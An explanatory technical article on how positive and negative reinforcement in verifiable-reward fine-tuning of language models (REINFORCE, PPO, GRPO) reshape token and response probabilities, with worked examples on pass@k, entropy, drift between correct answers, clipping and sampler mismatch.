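# Positive and Negative Reinforcement in Language Model Fine-Tuning: How Each Reshapes the Output Distribution

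## Training on right and wrong answers, and how coverage is measured

Positive and negative reinforcement are two ways to fine-tune, or further train, an existing language model. Positive reinforcement raises the probability of correct answers, and negative reinforcement lowers the probability of incorrect ones. Developers mostly use them together to improve models at mathematics, programming and other work where a program can check the result. Two models trained this way can have the same accuracy but differ greatly in how many problems they can solve, and in how many ways, when given more than one try.

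### A model as a probability distribution

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities: a token with logit $z_v$ gets $e^{z_v}$ divided by the sum of the same quantity over the whole vocabulary. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

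$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens already written. Reinforcement learning researchers call $\pi_\theta$ the policy.

A language model assigns probabilities to an enormous number of possible responses to a mathematics problem, and the correct ones may reach the answer in quite different ways. Even if each token in a 500-token response has a probability of 99%, that exact response has a probability of only 0.7%. Fine-tuning a base model shifts probability between responses. Because the probabilities always sum to one, making some responses more likely makes others less likely, and much of the subject concerns which responses lose probability.

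### The training loop

*Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, for a training loop. In each iteration, the current model generates several responses to each prompt in a batch. A program called a verifier marks each response correct or incorrect, for instance by comparing the final answer with a known one or by running unit tests. The training algorithm uses these results to adjust the model's parameters, and the loop repeats with the adjusted model. Samples from the current model are called on-policy, while samples from an older model or another source are called off-policy.

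The verifier replaces the reward model used in earlier methods, a second network trained to predict human preferences. In *Tulu 3*, a correct response received a fixed positive reward and any other response received zero. Other implementations use +1 and −1. Usually all the tokens in a response share one reward, so a solution with nine correct steps and an error in the tenth is penalized on all ten.

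A verdict of "correct" has no derivative with respect to the parameters, so the loop needs some way to turn verdicts into a direction of change. The standard way is a family of update rules that Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, named REINFORCE. For one sampled response the update is

$$\Delta\theta=\eta\,\bigl(r(x,y)-b\bigr)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

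The gradient term is the direction in parameter space that raises the log-probability of the sampled response fastest. The update moves the parameters along this direction in proportion to the step size $\eta$ and the advantage $r-b$, where $r$ is the reward and $b$ is the baseline. The update makes the response more probable when the advantage is positive and less probable when it is negative.

The rule follows the gradient of the expected reward, $\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)$. Since $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, this gradient equals the average of $r\,\nabla\log\pi$ over the model's own samples, which a finite batch can estimate. Subtracting a baseline does not change this average, because the probabilities sum to one and the gradient of a constant is zero. Williams proved that the estimate is unbiased for any baseline that does not depend on the sampled output. The baseline does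 change how individual responses affect the update. With rewards of 1 and 0, an incorrect response has no effect without a baseline, but a baseline of 0.25 gives it an advantage of −0.25, so the update lowers its probability.

### Splitting the objective in two

With rewards of +1 and −1, the expected reward is the total probability of the correct responses minus the total probability of the incorrect ones. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, split the training loss along that line:

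$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RLVR}}=\underbrace{-\,\mathbb{E}_x\Bigl[\sum_{y\ \text{correct}}\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\Bigr]}_{\text{PSR}}\;+\;\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_x\Bigl[\sum_{y\ \text{incorrect}}\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\Bigr]}_{\text{NSR}}$$

Training minimises this loss. The first term is positive sample reinforcement (PSR) and the second is negative sample reinforcement (NSR). To train on one term alone, Zhu and colleagues sampled and verified responses as usual, then updated the model only on the correct responses or only on the incorrect ones. Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) use the same division in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* and call it sample polarity.

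PSR closely resembles rejection sampling fine-tuning, a common form of supervised fine-tuning. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate a set of example texts. Rejection sampling fine-tuning builds that set by sampling from the model and keeping only the correct answers. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes this method and reinforcement learning with a single gradient formula, in which methods differ in where the responses come from and in the coefficient that multiplies $\nabla\log\pi$. Rejection sampling fine-tuning gives every correct response the same positive coefficient and doesn't penalize incorrect ones, so, like PSR, it only reinforces correct responses. The basic version samples from the initial model, so its data becomes more off-policy as training goes on. An online version samples from the current model instead. In *DeepSeekMath*'s tests with a 1.3-billion-parameter model,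 the two versions performed similarly early in training, and the online version did better later.

In language-model training, "negative reinforcement" means a penalty, which a psychologist would call punishment. In psychology, reinforcement is a consequence that makes a behaviour more likely, and punishment is one that makes it less likely. "Positive" and "negative" indicate whether the consequence adds or removes a stimulus, as the review *Working Dog Training for the Twenty-First Century* explains. Negative reinforcement in psychology therefore strengthens behaviour. For example, *Rethinking Negative Reinforcement in Zoo Animal Welfare* (Heidenreich and Pedersen, 2026) describes animals that keep charging or growling because it gets them distance from a person they want to avoid.

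### PPO and GRPO

Plain REINFORCE uses each batch of samples once. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) reports that taking several steps on the same batch with the bare objective often changed the policy destructively. To limit these changes, its method, PPO, multiplies the advantage by the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one (for a language model, an action is a token) and clips that ratio, typically to between 0.8 and 1.2. Once a token with a positive advantage has become 20% more probable than it was at sampling time, raising its probability further doesn't improve the objective. Likewise, once a token with a negative advantage has become 20% less probable, lowering its probability further doesn't improve the objective. PPO's baseline comes from a value function trained to predict the expected reward, which for language models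 is usually a second network about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which keeps the clipping but replaces the value function with the average reward of a group of responses sampled for the same prompt. Both methods commonly add a penalty for drifting away from a reference model. By 2025 most RLVR systems used GRPO, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025).

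GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so the advantage of response $i$ is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If two of eight responses in a group are correct, and correct responses earn a reward of 1 and incorrect ones 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25\times0.75}\approx0.433$. Each correct response gets an advantage of $0.75/0.433\approx+1.73$, and each incorrect one gets $-0.25/0.433\approx-0.58$. The advantages of the two correct responses sum to about +3.46, and those of the six incorrect ones sum to about −3.46. Rewards of +1 and −1 would give the same advantages, because the formula cancels any shift or rescaling of the rewards.

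Positive and negative advantages balance like this in every mixed group, but they are spread over different numbers of responses. If only one response in eight is correct, it gets +2.65 and each of the seven failures gets −0.38. If seven are correct, each gets +0.38 and the one failure gets −2.65. GRPO therefore strongly reinforces rare successes on hard problems and strongly penalizes rare failures on easy ones. If all eight responses are correct, or all eight are incorrect, every reward equals the mean, so the group provides no training signal.

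Dividing by the standard deviation is optional and disputed. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the division gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all the responses agree, and reports a proposal to drop it. Dropping it weakens the relative upward push on hard problems. With the division, the total upward push in a group with one success is about 66% of the push in an evenly split group; without it, the figure is 44%.

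*DeepSeekMath* provides weak early evidence that penalties help. It found that GRPO beat online rejection sampling fine-tuning, but GRPO used graded scores from a reward model while the other method used only right-or-wrong labels, so the penalty was not the only difference. The form of GRPO now common in RLVR, described in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), replaces the graded score with a verifier's 1 or 0.

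### Pass@k and entropy

The usual measure of coverage is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled responses is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, took the metric from earlier work on program synthesis and introduced the estimator that most researchers now use. Their model Codex solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100.

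Drawing exactly $k$ samples and checking for a success gives a noisy estimate, since each problem contributes only a yes or a no. Chen and colleagues instead drew a larger number $n$ of samples per problem, counted the $c$ correct ones, and computed

$$\text{pass@}k=\mathbb{E}_{\text{problems}}\left[1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

The fraction is the share of all possible choices of $k$ samples from the $n$ that contain no correct one. With eight samples, two correct and $k=4$, that is 15 choices out of 70, so the estimate is $1-15/70$, or 79%. Chen and colleagues showed that calculating the estimate directly from the observed success rate gives a result that is too low on average. Here that rate is 25%, so the result would be $1-0.75^4$, or 68%. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) lists two conditions for the proper estimator: the samples must be independent draws from the model, and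 $n$ must be reasonably large relative to $k$.

Pass@k scores a model as if an oracle picked the best of its $k$ responses. It is therefore a good guide to coverage, meaning the correct answers a model can still produce, but a poor guide to what a user with one try will get. It does not count distinct solutions, so a model that gives the same correct proof every time scores 100%. It also depends on the sampling temperature, a setting that flattens or sharpens the token probabilities. For one 679-million-parameter model, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because variety helps more when the model has more tries. Comparisons between training methods need to account for temperature.

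Entropy measures variety more directly. For the next token it is

$$\mathcal{H}=-\sum_v \pi_v\log\pi_v$$

Four equally likely tokens have an entropy of about 1.39, using natural logarithms, while probabilities of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% give about 0.17. Entropy is convenient because researchers can track its average over many tokens during training without a verifier. But high entropy doesn't prove coverage, because it can also come from variety among wrong answers or among rewordings of the same answer.

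Two hypothetical models show why measuring coverage at one value of $k$ is not enough. The first has a 5% chance of solving each problem on any attempt. The second always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest.

| Samples per problem ($k$) | 5% chance on every problem | Half always, half never |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 50% |
| 4 | 19% | 50% |
| 14 | 51% | 50% |
| 64 | 96% | 50% |

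With one sample, the second model looks ten times better, but from fourteen samples on it is behind. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) gives a less extreme example with two models and three problems. One model solves the problems with probabilities of 0.1%, 70% and 90%, and the other with 5%, 10% and 25%. The first leads 53% to 13% at pass@1, but by twenty samples the second leads 84% to 67%.

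At large $k$, pass@$k$ depends mostly on the problems the model rarely solves, because the others are almost certain to be solved at least once. A problem with a 5% success rate has a 96% chance of being solved within 64 samples, while one with a 0.1% success rate has a 6% chance. Training that raised accuracy on most problems but pushed a few from 5% down to 0.1% would look like progress at pass@1. Something like this does happen, since models trained by reinforcement learning can fall below their own base model at large $k$. But reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) pushes correct responses up and incorrect ones down in the same step, so we can't tell from that result alone which of the two signals reduces coverage, or why.

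## What a single update does to the probabilities

Positive and negative reinforcement are easiest to tell apart at a single position in a response, where the update raises or lowers the probability of the one token the model sampled. Because the softmax makes all the probabilities sum to one, the update also changes the probabilities of tokens the model didn't sample, including the alternatives that coverage depends on.

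### The softmax update

Call the drawn token $y$, and write $p_v$ for the probability of any token $v$. The log-probability of $y$ is its logit minus the logarithm of the softmax's denominator:

$$\log p_y=z_y-\log\sum_u e^{z_u}$$

A small increase in $z_y$ raises the first term by the same amount and the second by $p_y$ times that amount. A small increase in some other logit $z_v$ leaves the first term alone and raises the second by $p_v$ times the amount. One REINFORCE update therefore changes the logits by

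$$\Delta z_v=\eta\,(r-b)\times\begin{cases}1-p_y & \text{if } v=y\\ -p_v & \text{if } v\neq y\end{cases}$$

Reinforcing token $y$ raises its logit in proportion to $1-p_y$ and lowers every other token's logit in proportion to that token's probability. Penalizing $y$ reverses the direction of both changes. The same rule applies outside language models, and lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh present it as the "gradient bandit" algorithm for choosing repeatedly among a fixed set of actions. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) derives the factor $1-p_y$ for GRPO.

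The formula treats each logit as if it could change independently. In a real network, an update changes the logits through shared parameters, and this matters more for whole responses than for single tokens.

### Four tokens

Suppose the model has four options for the next token, A, B, C and D, with probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and it draws A. The table shows the result of one update with an advantage of +1 or −1 and a step size of 1. This step is far larger than a real training step, but it makes the changes visible. The last column shows what would happen if A were removed and the other probabilities were scaled up to sum to 1.

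| | Before | Reinforce A | Penalize A | Delete A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Ratio of B to C | 2.00 | 1.72 | 2.32 | 2.00 |
| Entropy | 1.14 | 0.94 | 1.20 | 0.90 |

If A and B both lead to correct answers, reinforcing A lowers the probability of B from 0.30 to 0.18. The total probability of a correct token still rises from 0.80 to 0.86, so accuracy improves, but the model samples the second solution less often. If A is wrong and B is right, penalizing A raises the probability of B from 0.30 to 0.43, even though the model never sampled B and no verifier checked it.

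Penalizing A also raises the probability of other wrong tokens. If B is the only correct option, C and D still gain about a quarter of the probability that A loses. Marking A incorrect gives no information about which of the other tokens should gain that probability.

The penalty raises entropy because A was the most likely token. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) points out that this is the usual case, since a model samples its likely tokens most often. Penalizing a rare token lowers entropy instead.

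Penalizing A raises B's logit by 0.30 and C's by only 0.15, so the ratio of B's probability to C's grows by a factor of $e^{0.15}$, from 2 to 2.32. If A's lost probability were instead shared out in proportion, as in a partial deletion, B would stay twice as likely as C. Reinforcing A shrinks the ratio by the same factor, to 1.72.

Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) proved the general version in *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure*. Let $\beta$ be the step size times the size of the negative advantage. Among the tokens the model didn't draw, a penalty multiplies the share of each token $v$ by $e^{\beta p_v}$, then rescales the shares to sum to one. The likelier tokens therefore gain share from the less likely ones, and the entropy among the undrawn tokens never rises. In the example it falls from 0.90 to 0.85, even though the entropy of the whole distribution rises. A's lead over the other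 tokens shrinks, while B's lead over C and D grows. A penalty rescales the undrawn tokens proportionally only when they are all equally likely.

### An extra factor in the published gradients

Zhu and colleagues give slightly different formulas in their analysis of NSR, where the drawn token's logit moves in proportion to $p_y(1-p_y)$ and every other token's logit in proportion to $p_y\,p_v$. They have the extra $p_y$ because they differentiate the token's probability rather than its logarithm. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) divides by $p_y$ to get the logarithmic version.

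The factor multiplies every logit change by the same number, so it changes the size of the update but not its direction. For A, it halves the step. For a drawn token with a probability of 1%, the logarithmic rule moves the logit by 0.99, while Zhu and colleagues' version moves it by about 0.01. Updates in their version are largest at a probability of one half and shrink to zero as the probability approaches 0 or 1, whereas under the logarithmic rule rare tokens get the largest updates. The same contrast appears in supervised fine-tuning, where *Beyond Log Likelihood* (2025) finds that training on the probability itself weakens the signal from low-probability tokens.

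The logarithmic rule better describes actual training. Sampling already favours likely tokens, so multiplying by $p_y$ again counts their probability twice. The loss in Zhu and colleagues' experiments, unlike the one they analyzed, divides the token's probability by its value at sampling time. The two values are equal at the first step on a batch, so the extra factor of $p_y$ cancels. This matters in practice because *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (2025) shows that low-probability tokens tend to dominate GRPO's updates.

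### Three claims about penalties

Zhu and colleagues infer from their gradients that NSR makes small updates to high-probability tokens, redistributes probability according to the model's existing probabilities, and stops updating the model once it stops making errors. All three claims are roughly right for a single update, but each has a drawback or limit that the formula alone doesn't show.

The claim about confident tokens follows from the factor $1-p_y$. Penalizing a token with a probability of 99% lowers its logit by 0.01, which barely changes the distribution. Zhu and colleagues think this protects grammar and other basic knowledge, since wrong answers contain many words that are fine in themselves. *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures the same effect for a whole distribution with $1-\sum_v p_v^2$, the average squared length of the logit update.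 This quantity is about 0.64 for the four-token example and 0.06 for probabilities of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1%.

However, when the model is confident, the factor protects its mistakes just as well as its grammar. Yeo and colleagues took failed answers to 20 mathematics problems, cut them off before a stretch of 32 tokens, and sampled 64 new continuations from each cut. With the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B-Base, continuations were correct 16% of the time when the stretch had high entropy and 7% when it had low entropy. With the 8-billion-parameter version, the figures were 16% and 3%. So the model tends to repeat its failures where it is most confident, which is also where an ordinary penalty has the least effect. Concentrating penalties on low-entropy tokens gave an average accuracy of 26.1% on six benchmarks, compared with 24.5% for even penalties and 22.9% for penalties concentrated on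 high-entropy tokens. These training runs used both positive and negative reinforcement, and reinforced all tokens of correct answers evenly.

*What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* concludes nearly the opposite, that failures in low-entropy regions are already rigid, so penalties there are mostly wasted. Its method, which gives larger penalties to failed responses whose uncertainty comes early, raised pass@256 by 10.0 points on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition. Both results can hold, because Yeo and colleagues moved the penalty between tokens of the same response, while this method moved it between whole responses, and only on prompts where every response had failed.

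The claim that lost probability is redistributed according to the model's prior is the best supported of the three. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) proves that when a few options hold nearly all the probability, most of what a penalized option loses goes to the others in that group. Very little goes to the thousands of tokens that would make no sense. Whether this helps depends on the prior. If C were the only correct token in the example, penalizing A would raise C from 0.15 to 0.19, but it would also raise B, which is wrong, from 0.30 to 0.43. A penalty could then reduce B only after the model sampled it and failed. *ExPO* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for whole responses, finding that penalties alone are ineffective unless the model already gives correct outputs a high probability.

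NSR makes no update when every sampled response to a prompt is correct, whereas PSR continues to reinforce those responses. NSR's updates stop gradually as the model improves. With eight responses per prompt and an error rate of 5%, about a third of groups still contain at least one error. Zhu and colleagues describe this stopping as part of a unique advantage of NSR, but GRPO also gets no signal from an all-correct group.

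If the model never solves a prompt, GRPO ignores its group of eight failures, while NSR penalizes all eight equally each time the prompt comes up. The probabilities on solved prompts also keep changing, because updates on other prompts change the shared parameters. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) warns against assuming that the effect of one penalty holds over a whole training run, since other parts of training, particularly positive learning, can alter that effect as the model changes.

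### Comparison with an entropy bonus

If the goal is to keep alternatives available, a more obvious approach is to reward the model for having high entropy. This entropy bonus is a standard tool in reinforcement learning, and Zhu and colleagues derive its gradient for comparison:

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal H}{\partial z_v}=-p_v\,(\log p_v+\mathcal H)$$

The entropy bonus lowers the logit of any token more probable than $e^{-\mathcal H}$ and raises the logit of any token less probable than that. In the four-token example the threshold is about 0.32, so A becomes less probable and the other three become more probable. Penalizing A makes B 44% more probable, C 24% and D 12%, whereas one step of size 1 on the entropy bonus makes B only 10% more probable, C 21% and D 18%. Under the bonus, the least probable token therefore gains proportionally more than the second most probable one.

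The entropy bonus also doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct, so it pushes A down even when A is correct. It also acts strongly on tokens the model is confident about. At probabilities of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1%, the bonus lowers the top logit by 0.13, more than four times as much as a penalty would, before either is multiplied by its coefficient. The model is confident about most tokens in a written solution, and *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) argues that raising their entropy can degrade performance.

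Small shifts of probability to senseless tokens add up over a long response. *TRE* (2026) notes that a language model chooses from about 150,000 tokens, very few of which make sense at any given point. If a bonus moved 0.1% of the probability to senseless tokens at each step, 39% of 500-token responses would contain at least one such token. In *TRE*'s tests, the weakest bonus gave significant gains at a horizon of 32 steps but not at 512.

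*Beyond the Sampled Token* (Peng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses a toy problem in which the model picks three actions in a row from four options, and six of the possible sequences earn a reward. After training with GRPO, the model produced only one of the six. With an entropy bonus added, it produced all six, but its accuracy was only 48% because the bonus also spread probability over actions that led to no reward. For real language models, *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) reports that entropy bonuses bring little gain, and attributes this to the huge number of possible responses and the rarity of good ones.

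In practice, the comparison is less clean than the formulas suggest because Zhu and colleagues added a very weak entropy bonus to all their training runs, including NSR. Because PSR had the same bonus, though, the bonus can't explain the differences between PSR and NSR.

### From tokens to whole responses

The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so an update on a response consists of one update per token, all with the same sign. If each position had independent logits and the step size were 1, penalizing 500 tokens that each had 99% probability would make the response only about 5 to 10% less likely, while penalizing a single uncertain token like A would make it 35% less likely. Most of the effect therefore comes from the few positions where the model gave other tokens substantial probability.

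If the logits are independent, penalizing a response doesn't change the next-token probabilities at positions the response never reached. Dong and Qin (2026), in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, work through the smallest case, the four strings *aa*, *ab*, *ba* and *bb*, when the model has drawn *ab*. If the model chose among whole strings with a single softmax, penalizing *ab* would change the ratio of *ba* to *bb*, just as penalizing A changed the ratio of B to C. A model that writes one character at a time has a separate softmax after each prefix, and the update doesn't change the one after *b*. The branch starting with *b* therefore gains probability as a whole, while the ratio of *ba* to *bb* stays the same. The distortion in the four-token example thus applies to rival tokens at the same position, but not to complete solutions further down a branch that the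 model didn't take. In a neural network this isn't exact, because the shared parameters carry some of the change over to other prefixes.

Giving every step in an answer the same score causes more trouble, because it also penalizes the correct steps in a wrong answer. If A is a correct step that came before an arithmetic error, its probability still drops from 0.50 to 0.32.

In GRPO, correct answers that contain the same step offset some of this damage. If two of eight responses are correct and all eight open with the same sentence, the advantages on that sentence sum to zero and its probability does not change, provided every token has equal weight. NSR drops the two positive terms and keeps the six penalties. *TTPO* (2026), a method that applies GRPO only to failed answers, faces the same problem and penalizes only half of their tokens, leaving out the likely ones.

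Even with both signals present, the offset is incomplete. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*. They took questions with both right and wrong responses, made one GRPO update on each question from the same starting model, and measured how much likelier the correct responses became. For many questions the correct responses became only slightly likelier, and for some they became less likely. When they set the negative advantages to zero, the gains were often several times larger. The worst cases were questions whose "wrong" responses were nearly right or had the right answer in the wrong format. They attribute this to the model representing similar passages in similar ways, so that penalizing a good step in a failed answer also makes the same step less likely in a successful one.

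Those penalties still helped. Some correct responses gained more probability with them than without them. When Deng and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on positive advantages alone, its average performance was 1.3% lower than with full GRPO.

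## Why the two signals agree on average and differ in practice

Every response is either correct or incorrect, so the two probabilities sum to one. If $P$ is the probability that the model answers a prompt correctly, then

$$\nabla_\theta P=-\nabla_\theta(1-P)$$

On average, PSR follows the left side and NSR the right, and the two sides are the same vector. With exact gradients, raising the probability of correct answers and lowering the probability of incorrect ones would therefore be the same update. Any difference between them must come from sampling or from the ways real training departs from plain REINFORCE.

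Suppose only B is correct in the four-token example. PSR makes an update when the model draws B, and NSR makes one when it draws A, C or D. On average, each signal changes the logits of A, B, C and D by −0.15, +0.21, −0.045 and −0.015. A penalty on A raises the logits of C and D, but the less frequent penalties on C and D themselves outweigh that increase.

In REINFORCE, the two signals differ only in their baseline. With rewards of 1 and 0, a baseline of 0 gives correct responses an advantage of 1 and incorrect ones an advantage of 0, which is PSR. A baseline of 1 gives advantages of 0 and −1, which is NSR. Davis and Recht (2025) prove more generally, in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, that if a method gives correct responses a weight of $b$ and incorrect ones a weight of $a$, its average update is $(b-a)\nabla P$. Since $b-a$ is 1 for both PSR and NSR,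 their average updates are the same.

Davis and Recht also let the weights depend on how many responses in the group are correct, which changes the size of the average update but not its direction. For example, averaging over only the correct responses divides the gradient by roughly $P$, and averaging over only the incorrect ones divides it by roughly $1-P$. On a prompt the model solves 10% of the time, that makes the PSR update about nine times as large as the NSR update. Implementations that normalize this way put different emphasis on hard and easy prompts, though the average direction for each prompt is still the same for both signals.

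### Random drift between correct answers

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, A and B, both correct and each with a probability of 0.5. NSR makes no update because there is no wrong answer to penalize. PSR reinforces whichever answer the model draws. With a step size of 1, drawing A raises its probability to 0.73. A's probability then rises to 0.82 if the next draw is also A and falls to 0.39 if it is B.

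The log-odds of A against B (the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities) don't change on average. When A's probability is 0.73, for example, they rise by 0.54 with a probability of 73% and fall by 1.46 with a probability of 27%, so the expected change is zero. But nothing returns the model to an even split, so the log-odds follow a random walk, and the model can end up strongly favouring one answer only because of the order of the draws.

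The walk slows as the probabilities become more lopsided. Once A has a probability of 99%, drawing it again adds only 0.02 to the log-odds, while drawing B would subtract 1.98. The model can therefore recover, but it draws B only about once in a hundred tries. A smaller step size also slows the walk. With a step size of 0.01, the log-odds typically take about 10,000 draws to drift by 1, rather than one draw.

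NSR also has much less of this noise when the model makes some errors. Suppose the correct answers A and B have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, and a wrong answer has 0.1. With a step size of 1, both signals raise the log-odds of A against B by an average of 0.03 per draw. The standard deviation is about 0.9 under PSR and 0.09 under NSR, because NSR makes the same update whichever correct answer the model draws. NSR's noise mostly affects the balance between different wrong answers, which doesn't matter for coverage.

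GRPO subtracts the average reward and then divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. In this example, the subtraction alone gives a standard deviation of 0.12, close to NSR's, because the average reward on an easy prompt is close to NSR's baseline of 1. On a hard prompt the average is close to PSR's baseline of 0, so GRPO behaves more like PSR.

Biologists call the same kind of random walk genetic drift, in which one of two equally fit variants can take over a population by chance. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, use a standard model of genetic drift to describe GRPO. They find that GRPO keeps the ratio between correct answers constant on average, but noise moves the ratio until one answer takes over. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) makes the same comparison and finds that the fluctuations shrink with the square root of the group size.

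### Can a model get stuck for good?

Whether the drift can become permanent depends on the update rule. Several proofs concern the natural policy gradient, which rescales the ordinary gradient to account for how strongly each parameter affects the probabilities. For a softmax, it divides the advantage by the drawn option's probability and adds the result to that option's logit. Ordinary gradient updates shrink as an option approaches certainty, but natural gradient updates don't.

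*Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas et al., 2020) calls an update committal if it tends to make the model repeat what it just did. A low baseline makes updates more committal because more of the advantages are positive. The paper considers a choice between two options worth 1 and 0. It proves that with a constant baseline below 0 and a fixed step size, the natural gradient has a positive probability of choosing the worse option forever. In an experiment with a baseline of −1, between 5% and 22% of runs ended on the worse option, depending on the step size.

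They also found that reducing variance doesn't always solve the problem. With three options worth 1, 0.7 and 0, the baseline that minimizes the variance of the natural gradient can still leave the model stuck on the second-best option. A baseline between 0.7 and 1 guarantees that the model reaches the best one, even though it makes the updates noisier. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that subtracting the current average reward also lets the natural gradient reach the best option, with a suitable step size. It attributes this to less aggressive updates rather than lower variance.

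Chung and colleagues prove that, with two options and the ordinary softmax gradient, the policy converges in probability to the better option whatever the baseline. Convergence may be slow, though, and in their experiments the policy sometimes stayed near the worse option when the baseline was negative.

The result about getting stuck on a wrong answer doesn't apply directly to PSR, because PSR's baseline is 0 rather than below 0, so drawing a wrong answer produces no update. But PSR can make the model converge to one of several correct answers. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) proves that if every option has a positive reward and there is no baseline, the natural gradient can make the policy converge to any one of them. The argument carries over to two equally correct answers, A and B. Each draw of A raises A's log-odds by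 at least the step size, so B's probability can shrink exponentially, and there is a positive chance that the model never draws B again.

With the ordinary gradient, B's probability shrinks too slowly for that. Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits*, prove that no option's probability falls faster than in proportion to $1/t$, where $t$ is the number of updates, so the model keeps drawing every option. They also prove that the ordinary gradient reaches the best option with a constant step size, and *Small steps no more* (2025) extends this to any constant step size. However, the 2025 proof assumes that no two options have the same reward, so it doesn't cover two equally correct answers, which is the case that matters most for coverage.

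A real training run ends after a limited number of updates, so it matters less whether an answer is lost permanently or would recover very slowly. An answer whose probability has fallen to 0.01% is effectively gone, even if the model would eventually have sampled it again.

### Length, clipping and repeated updates

The equal-gradient identity assumes that each response's gradient gets the same weight, whatever the response contains. Some implementations divide it by the response's length $L$ instead. Then the average updates are no longer equal:

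$$\text{PSR update}=\text{NSR update}+\eta\,\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{1}{L}\right]$$

The extra term pushes the model towards shorter responses. Per token, PSR reinforces short correct answers most strongly, while NSR penalizes long wrong answers most weakly. Two runs that differ only in the sign of their training signal can therefore end up producing responses of different lengths, and any comparison of their coverage must account for this.

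Clipping creates another difference when the algorithm makes several updates on the same batch. PPO's probability ratio largely corrects for the samples becoming off-policy, but clipping cuts off the signal at different points for PSR and NSR.

Clipping restricts NSR more when the model is usually right and PSR more when it is usually wrong. Suppose the model chooses between one correct token and one wrong token, and PPO clips at its usual 20% change in probability. If the correct token starts at 0.9, NSR's gradient becomes zero once the wrong token has fallen from 0.10 to 0.08, while PSR never reaches its limit because a probability of 0.9 can't rise by 20%. If the correct token starts at 0.1, PSR's gradient becomes zero at 0.12, while NSR can continue until the wrong token has fallen from 0.90 to 0.72, which leaves the correct one at 0.28.

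*Rate or Fate?* shows that neither clipping nor the probability ratio affects the average direction of training when the steps are small enough. Their effect depends on how far the model moves between batches, which varies between training setups.

### Sampling from a different distribution

Training software doesn't always sample from the model's own probabilities. It may change the temperature or use top-p sampling, which keeps the most likely tokens until their total probability reaches a chosen share and drops the rest. If the training code then computes gradients from the original probabilities, the baseline starts to affect the average update.

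Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026), in *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR*, work out the effect. Let $\pi$ be the model's next-token probabilities and $\mu$ the probabilities used for sampling. Adding a constant $c$ to every advantage changes the logits by an average of

$$\eta\,c\,(\mu-\pi)$$

Adding the same constant to every response's advantage doesn't change the average update when the model and the sampler have the same distribution. When their distributions differ, a positive constant pulls the model towards the sampler, and a negative one pushes it away. PSR's advantages are exactly 1 higher than NSR's on every response, so the two signals then have different average updates.

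In the four-token example, top-p sampling at 0.95 drops D and raises the probabilities of A, B and C to 0.526, 0.316 and 0.158. Compared with NSR, PSR with a step size of 1 then lowers D's logit by an average of 0.05 per draw and raises the other three logits, A's the most.

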